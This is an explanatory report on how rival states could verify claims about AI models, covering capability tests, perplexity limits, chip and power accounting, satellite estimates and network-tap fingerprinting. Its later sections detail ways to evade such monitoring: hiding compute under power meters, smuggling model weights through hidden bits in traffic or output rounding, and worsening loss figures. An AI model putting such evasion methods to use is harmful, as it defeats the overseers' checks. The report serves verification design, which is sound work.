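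Outsiders can also find abilities that a model's usual testers miss. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) let anyone enter an AI system in two hacking contests. The best AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of a contest with 400 teams and the top 10 per cent of one with 8,000, for $7,500 in prize money. Petrov and Volkov say some earlier evaluations had "dramatically underestimated" what AI could do. A state can hardly open a secret model to the public, so this method works best for models that rivals can already examine.

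How much effort a verifier needs to put into elicitation depends on whose use of the model it fears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of matching the resources spent on elicitation to those of the people who might misuse the model. Between rival states, the verifier fears use by the prover itself, which has its own engineers, chips and knowledge of how it trained the model. A visiting team with a week of access would struggle to match those resources.

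### Once or every time

When a state boasts about its model, one successful demonstration proves that the model can do a task. It doesn't show how often the model will succeed, which a military planner also wants to know.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try and 100 per cent when given four chances. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most generous and strictest scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

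Kelly and colleagues built each question family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

A state can mislead its rival without lying by quoting one of these scores without saying which. The model with the 80-point gap could solve almost every family when given four chances, but solved fewer than one in five reliably. The generous score is the right check on a claim that a model can't help make a pathogen, since one success may be enough, while the strict score matters for a claim that a model can defend a power grid.

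### Leaked and worn-out questions

Test questions can end up in a model's training data without any cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text, including discussions of published tests.

Testers can check whether a model has already seen a test's questions by writing new ones that are just as hard. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 old questions correctly but only 70 of 100 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points, so a 20-point gap suggests that the model had seen the old questions, or that the new ones are harder than their writers thought. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch and have published only about a fifth of them.

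Even an unleaked test eventually stops distinguishing between strong models, because their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model answering from knowledge can't score much above 93. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its errors.

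Rivals would therefore need a steady supply of new and, each year, harder questions, even if hardware could keep each set secret during the test. MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development halted, judges in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that in 2026 capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It suggests that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed development.

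### What rivals could agree to measure

*Artificiality's First Exam* treats an examinee as a model paired with a budget. An agreement between states would also have to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the time allowed for elicitation and the treatment of refusals. Otherwise each side could choose the conditions that gave the score it wanted.

A capability test might measure a model's own success at dangerous tasks, or how much the model helps people with them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People without specialist training write attack plans, and evaluators compare plans written with the model's help against plans written without it. They also compare the same people's plans before and after those people get access to the model.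 The model reaches the threshold if both comparisons show a rise of at least 10 per cent of the scoring range on one of the agreed measures, and the results are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Unlike most tests, this one has an alarm threshold that is stated in advance. But a rival checking a claim of weakness would need a different rule, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the measured rise is 8 per cent of the range, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The model stays below the 10 per cent threshold, yet the true rise could be as high as 17 per cent. A cautious rival would accept the claim only if the top of the margin were also below 10 per cent, which would require more participants or a weaker model.

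States could also combine many tests into a single index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an error range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could tell from this score whether the model was legal. Epoch estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the error range covers about five months of progress. An index also averages over abilities, so a model could stay below the limit while being unusually good at the one ability a rival fears.

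### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't use tasks at all. Language models start by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well they do it. Testers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

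where *N* is the number of tokens. A lower number means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers by log-perplexity and published OpenAI's own figures. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model OpenAI did not name. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and Daley raised the same concern about verification data shared between states.

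*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer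 that broke it.

States may have little time to decide. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The data cover only 13 models and a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the sudden change.

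Perplexity has two strengths as a measure for rivals. It needs no clever prompts, tools or repeated attempts, so much of the elicitation problem disappears. Every token also counts as a measurement, so a long text gives a precise average. If the values of −ln *pᵢ* have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over a million tokens has a standard error of about 0.0015. The real error would be somewhat larger, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

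Comparing two developers' models is harder, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.90, and another splits it into 180 tokens with an average of 0.65. The total is 117 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. The United States and China would still have to agree on what text to use and how much of it should be in Chinese.

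### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. He illustrated this with four OpenAI models, whose scores on a combined capability measure appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

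| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that most of the company's progress in that period came from later training.

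Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss figure worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. That would be a serious flaw in a test between rivals, because the side being tested would pass without giving up any capability.

The third objection is that a limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Tracking the capability of finished models brings back the elicitation problem that perplexity avoids.

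In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best published models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would continue under a cap, with an error range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to secret models, or to a world where developers put all their effort into getting around a cap. The share would probably be higher in that world, since developers would move people and chips to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

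### A score limit and a yield limit

A limit on AI test scores would be similar to the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, since each side had to estimate the other's yields indirectly, from seismic measurements. Those estimates could be too high or too low, whereas poor elicitation nearly always makes a model's score too low.

A score limit should therefore be set well below the ability the two sides fear. Suppose they want to prevent models that can complete half of a set of attack tasks. If better elicitation can raise a score by 40 per cent, as in the study by Wei and colleagues, the limit should be no higher than 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 36 per cent. If it can double the score, the limit should be 25 per cent. The prover will object that this also bans models that could not complete half the tasks even with better elicitation.

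A model's score can rise after the test if someone gives the same weights better tools or more attempts, whereas the yield of a nuclear test is fixed once the device has exploded. A score would therefore need an expiry date, and the two sides would have to test again whenever elicitation methods improved.

They would also need a way to calibrate their tests. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 gave seismologists an independent measurement of yield, but no such measurement exists for an AI model's capabilities. If American and Chinese testers examined the same published model, the difference between their scores would show how much the weaker team had missed, though both might have missed something else. A correction based on that difference might not work for a secret model, just as the yield formula for Semipalatinsk gave the wrong results for Novaya Zemlya.

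## Counting chips, energy and operations

A rival can estimate how many operations went into training a model from the chips, buildings and electricity involved, a method called compute accounting. Unlike a test score, the number of operations doesn't depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. Compute accounting can show whether a state had the means for a large training run, but the number of operations is only loosely related to what the model can do.

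### From chips to operations

The total is a product of four terms:

operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the fastest a chip can calculate, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that rate a job actually reaches, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

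100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26

An American rule in force from 2023 to 2025 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few developers publish totals for their largest models, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At the rates above, that many chips would perform 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

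Errors in the four terms multiply, so a verifier who overestimates each by 20 per cent gets a total about twice the true one. The peak rate depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, so a treaty would have to specify which operations its limit counts.

### Finding the chips

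New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory these processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. If a rival makes its own chips, as China does, it would have to let the monitors into its factories.

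Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Even if only a few hundred thousand chips have no known owner, they are enough for several training runs of the size calculated above.

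Sales records also miss smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through universities and some through South-East Asia. Chinese companies rent chips abroad too, which a count of chips in China would miss. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a newspaper estimate that these rentals amount to the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in 2026.

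Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, which isn't limited to AI chips, is more than 24 gigawatts at over 1,000 sites, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data.

Monitors could also check a chip's location remotely. In the method that AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes, servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

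distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Satellite positioning would be less reliable, because its signals often don't get through a data centre's walls and a cheat can fake them.

The chip signs its reply with a private key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main security problem, since another device could then reply in the chip's place. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, judges timed signals backed by physical inspections the most practical way to verify chips' locations, but warns of "significant shortcomings". CSET was considering how American regulators could find smuggled American chips. Including Huawei's chips would require China's agreement.

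Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips. Scher and Thiergart note that counting could start immediately, and that cameras left behind could show that no declared chip leaves. They would track chips rather than buildings, because several data centres can share one training run. Barnett expects difficulty at military sites, where a state may refuse to admit anyone.

Once both sides know how many chips there are, they can account for how the chips were used. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the operator keeps a register of every job and the verifier checks it. The operator must also show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A secret run of 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation would use 69 million of them, so the operator would have to account for at least 68 per cent of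 the hours. If chips at other sites could contribute to the run, the operator would have to account for a larger share.

### Horinger from above

A rival can estimate a data centre's capacity without entering it. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, based mainly on satellite images.

AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can see it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how to get from there to the power that the computers can use:

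IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies four finished buildings at the site with dense cooling and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. It leaves out a zone of almost identical buildings that have few cooling towers and probably hold less powerful computers.

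Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. In some images the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves during the exposure, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Epoch AI also assumed, based on a local report, that only about 76 per cent of the racks were full. Its record for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the computers' power use at 170 megawatts.

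Huawei's sales figures, assuming four months between sale and installation, suggested which chips were in the racks. Dividing the power by the expected draw of each chip, including its share of the server's draw, gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure corresponds to 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second.

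At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, Horinger could perform 5 × 10^26 8-bit operations. Uncertainty about the chips alone gives a range of 2.2 × 10^26 to 8.7 × 10^26. If utilisation could be between 30 and 50 per cent, the range widens to between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27. Even the lowest figure is above the old American reporting threshold, so a rival could be fairly sure that Horinger has the capacity for a large training run. The images don't show whether one took place, or whose it was.

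Such estimates have sometimes been good enough to test a claim. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had only 350 megawatts of cooling, although its owner had claimed a gigawatt. The site has grown since, and Cottier and Bye now estimate that it has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five. Its worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outside fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power (range 30 to 79 per cent).

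Small sites are the main gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This threshold is compute monitoring's closest equivalent to the test-ban network's 500-tonne threshold. A site just below 10 megawatts could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and reach 10^26 in less than ten months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes sites with more than 100,000 H100s as hard to hide, but still describes undeclared chips as a significant challenge.

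### One power reading, many workloads

Satellite images give the number of chips and roughly how fast they are, but not how heavily they were used. A power meter seems a good way to measure that, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation a dishonest operator could hide from a power meter.

In one threat model, the prover declares one job and may secretly run another on the same chips. The verifier measures the power feed with a meter the prover can't falsify, and other checks have confirmed that the declared job ran. The prover controls everything else, including the data, the number format, the chip's clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

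The power *P* that the meter records is

*P* = *rF* + *P₀*

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P₀* is the power the chip uses for everything else, such as cooling and idling. If *r* were fixed, the verifier could calculate *F*. But *r* depends on what the chip is doing. On A100 chips, changing the number format altered it by a factor of up to 13.5, and changing the values of the data by a factor of 1.9. Where the data were stored made a difference of only 4 per cent. The team couldn't vary the clock speed and assumed that it would add a factor of about 1.5.

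The measured operations used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations, and the meter would show the same total.

A cheat has room to hide work because the same job can draw different amounts of power. The verifier has to accept any power reading that the declared job could honestly produce. A prover who runs that job on less power than the highest acceptable reading can use the difference for other work.

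### The bound β

Kimpson and colleagues express the most work that could be hidden as β, a share of what the chip could do if it ran the declared number format at its peak rate for the whole period. Two things limit β. The first is energy:

energy limit = [*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low) + Δ*P₀*/*F*_max] ÷ *r*_hidden

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity the declared job uses. *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy an operation in that job could take, and *r*_hidden is the least a hidden operation could take. Δ*P₀* is the uncertainty about the chip's other power use, and *F*_max is the chip's peak rate.

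The second limit is time, since hidden work has to fit into the part of the period that the declared job leaves free:

time limit = (1 − *h*) × γ

γ is how much faster the chip can run the hidden job's number format than the declared one. β is the smaller of the two limits. A larger declared job provides more cover but leaves less time, so the cheat does best somewhere in between.

Suppose the declared job uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden one uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. The measurements were 2.19 picojoules for *r*_high, 1.10 for *r*_low and 0.51 for *r*_hidden, and the uncertainty about other power use came to 0.13 picojoules per operation. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42:

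energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

So the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden operations are 8-bit. An ordinary training run at about 40 per cent utilisation is close to the worst case, though in practice a second job couldn't use all the time the first spent waiting.

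The bound assumes that the declared job, the hidden job and the idle power are all at their most favourable for a cheater at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built a working method of cheating. They ran an honest job on data that took a lot of energy to process, then ran the same job on data that took less and added hidden work until the energy matched. In ten-second trials, the hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the alarm, almost twice the 0.22 used by the declared job. The true worst case is somewhere between 0.41 and the bound of 1.16.

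The verifier can lower the bound by learning more or by assuming more about the cheat. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared job has shown how much energy it takes | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two neural-network layers the team measured | 0.071 |
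| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Re-running lowers β to 0.34 only if the chip's clock speed is known. Otherwise β stays at about 1. No method for checking the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might one day pick it up from the chip's radio emissions.

The next step, to 0.071, is an untested assumption. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which is useless, so it is reasonable to expect useful secret work to use more. But two examples don't establish a minimum for all useful work, and a government with good engineers would look for useful operations that need less energy.

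If a verifier is worried only about secret training and assumes that such training needs 16-bit numbers, the first figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66. That assumption may not hold for newer chips. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses an 8-bit format, though not the 8-bit whole numbers that Kimpson and colleagues tested.

All the figures come from one type of chip in one computing cluster. The team read the energy from a counter on the chip, whereas an inspector's meter would also pick up losses in cables and cooling, loosening the bound. They did not extend the formula to a whole data centre, where the prover could also choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips.

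### What Horinger could hide

Applying β to Horinger can therefore only illustrate the scale of the problem. If Huawei's chips behave like A100s and process 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit rate, the site could perform at most 6.2 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 90 days.

| Case | β | Operations that could be hidden in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.16 | 7.2 × 10^26 |
| Cheating schedule that the team built | 0.41 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
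| All the added conditions | 0.059 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

In the first two cases, a training run above the old American threshold of 10^26 operations could go unnoticed. The second figure is almost as large as the total for the example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days. With all the added conditions, the hidden remainder is still slightly more than 10,000 chips could do in 90 days.

The hidden work also grows with time. At the lowest rate, it would pass 10^26 operations after about eight months, and a state with several such sites could get there sooner by dividing the run between them. A limit on a single training run would therefore require checking what the chips were doing as well as how much power they drew. Kimpson and colleagues think the rhythm of the power draw might help with this, because training repeats the same steps, but they didn't test it.

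### From operations to ability

How much a verifier can infer about a model from an accurate compute total depends partly on when the developer trained the model, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the reduction at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Barnett, who works at MIRI, gives a range of 3 to 60 from several studies.

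The table shows what these rates would mean for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Factor of 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the 3.7 × 10^25 operations that Horinger could hide under the strictest conditions would be enough to train such a model within a year. A site of 10,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could train one in 90 days after about 13 months of progress at that rate. At a factor of 60, less than four months of progress would be needed before the 90-day run.

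Researchers disagree so widely because they can't measure progress in methods directly and have to compare models that differ in size, data and much else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that ability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether progress has a single rate. It estimates that most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a state training in small hidden sites would benefit less than the table suggests.

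A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would therefore take 6 × 30 billion × 100 billion, or 1.8 × 10^22 operations. A limit of 10^26 operations would be more than 5,000 times higher. The rivals could agree to count the compute that produced the answers as well, but the stronger model's own training might have taken place years earlier in another country. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a small total that a model is weak without also knowing where its training data came from.

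Total training compute also leaves out the compute spent on each answer, which can improve a model's results after training. Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a few, so a state could use it at sites that satellites would not detect. But if a dangerous result needed a lot of compute at run time, only large sites could produce it, and monitors might already be watching those.

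Compute accounting is more useful for setting a ceiling. If a state claimed that it had trained a model with 10^28 operations at Horinger since the summer, its rival could dismiss the claim, because the site would need about five years at 40 per cent utilisation. But the estimate couldn't rule out a stronger model trained with a more efficient method, on rented chips abroad or at a site nobody had found.

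## Checking which model ran

Counting chips and metering their power can put an upper limit on how much work a data centre did, but can't show which model did it. A state could submit a weak model for testing and run a stronger one the next day. To detect this, a verifier can collect fingerprints of all data entering and leaving the data centre, then repeat a random sample of the work with the tested model. If it reproduces the recorded answers, the verifier has good evidence that they came from that model.

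*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to take the fingerprints. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes the system around it. Both designs still need testing in hardware.

### Following one answer through the system

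The device is a network tap on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world.

1. A user's question passes through the tap on its way in, and the model's answer passes through on its way out. The tap calculates a hash of each group of data packets.

2. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. Both sides note when each hash arrives.

3. The prover stores the questions and answers, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.

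4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover can't predict the choice or alter the stored data, because altered data would no longer match the hashes.

5. The prover loads the data behind those hashes into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre, along with the model's weights and a record of the settings.

6. The sealed cluster hashes everything again. The data must match the tap's hashes, and the weights must match the hash of the model that took the test.

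7. The cluster re-runs the request and compares its answer with the recorded one. The verifier learns only whether they match.

Hashes can reveal very short messages. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up each token of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens together.

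In the team's worst case, the prover would have to store 1.26 billion gigabytes a year for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of the taps at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost if they cover only the links to the outside world. The cables between the chips are harder to tap because they carry far more data.

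A dishonest prover might do secret work on the chips and hide the results in innocent-looking traffic. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden information. The tap therefore includes a filter that overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them together. Each side commits to a number and then reveals it, and the device combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

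### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

An information barrier for warheads creates a dilemma over who should supply the machine. In Cankaya's overview, each side brings its own machine. Cankaya thinks it is almost impossible to make a chip that both governments trust. Researchers have built a flaw into a chip just by changing the impurities in its silicon, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the flaw.

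The two sides need to agree only on simple optical parts. A fibre splitter can be two strands of glass fused together, which send the same light to two places. At the tap, the verifier's chip calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that chip sends. The prover calculates the same hashes and confirms that the chip is sending nothing else.

The verifier's chip could still leak secrets through the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the prover's device receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter lets the verifier's chip check that the prover's device didn't change the hashes.

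The sealed cluster contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set re-runs the sample, and a result leaves the cluster only if every set produces the same one. Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chips the question, withholds the recorded answer and compares the two answers itself. This prevents chips that a rival has tampered with from simply copying the recorded answer.

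The system works only if guards and sensors ensure that no cable bypasses the tap and no signal escapes by radio or through the power lines. The sealed cluster needs the strictest protection, because the verifier's computers there handle the prover's weights and customer data. A machine rigged to return a different result from the others could leak one bit each time, so the two sides would have to limit how often results may differ. The system also covers only data centres the verifier knows about.

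### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. If every check of a false record exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,000 checks give 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Records checked | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
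| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger data centre doesn't require more checks for the same result.

However, a small share of requests can still be a large number. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent is 17 million. If the prover used a secret model for only 1,000 requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have a 0.02 per cent chance of finding one on a given day, and about 6 per cent over a year. Random checks can therefore show that the tested model handles nearly all requests, but they can't rule out a few important uses of another model. Loading the secret model might be easier to notice, since its weights would have to pass through the tap too.

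### Why a secret cheat is easier to deter

A state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it has to avoid discovery. Cankaya borrows a rule for such cases from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > expected gain

If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught, the verifier needs only a slightly better than 20 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating.

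A state that cheats secretly has to succeed every time, unlike an open attacker, who can try again after failing. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent each month, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks instead of relying on a perfect one.

As in Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. If the gain were 100 and the loss from being caught were still 50, a state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

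### Mismatches without cheating

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of additions for each token. A tiny difference can occasionally change which token the model produces, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

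A verifier could tolerate small differences, but a cheat could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a good check with some tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would add up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Exact matching would close this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same requests repeatedly with two widely used programs for running models. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, the software, the number format, the way the model was split across chips, and the number of requests a chip handled at once (the batch size) stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

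The one exception came from code that some compressed models use, in which several parts of the chip add to the same number in no fixed order. A prover could avoid that code.

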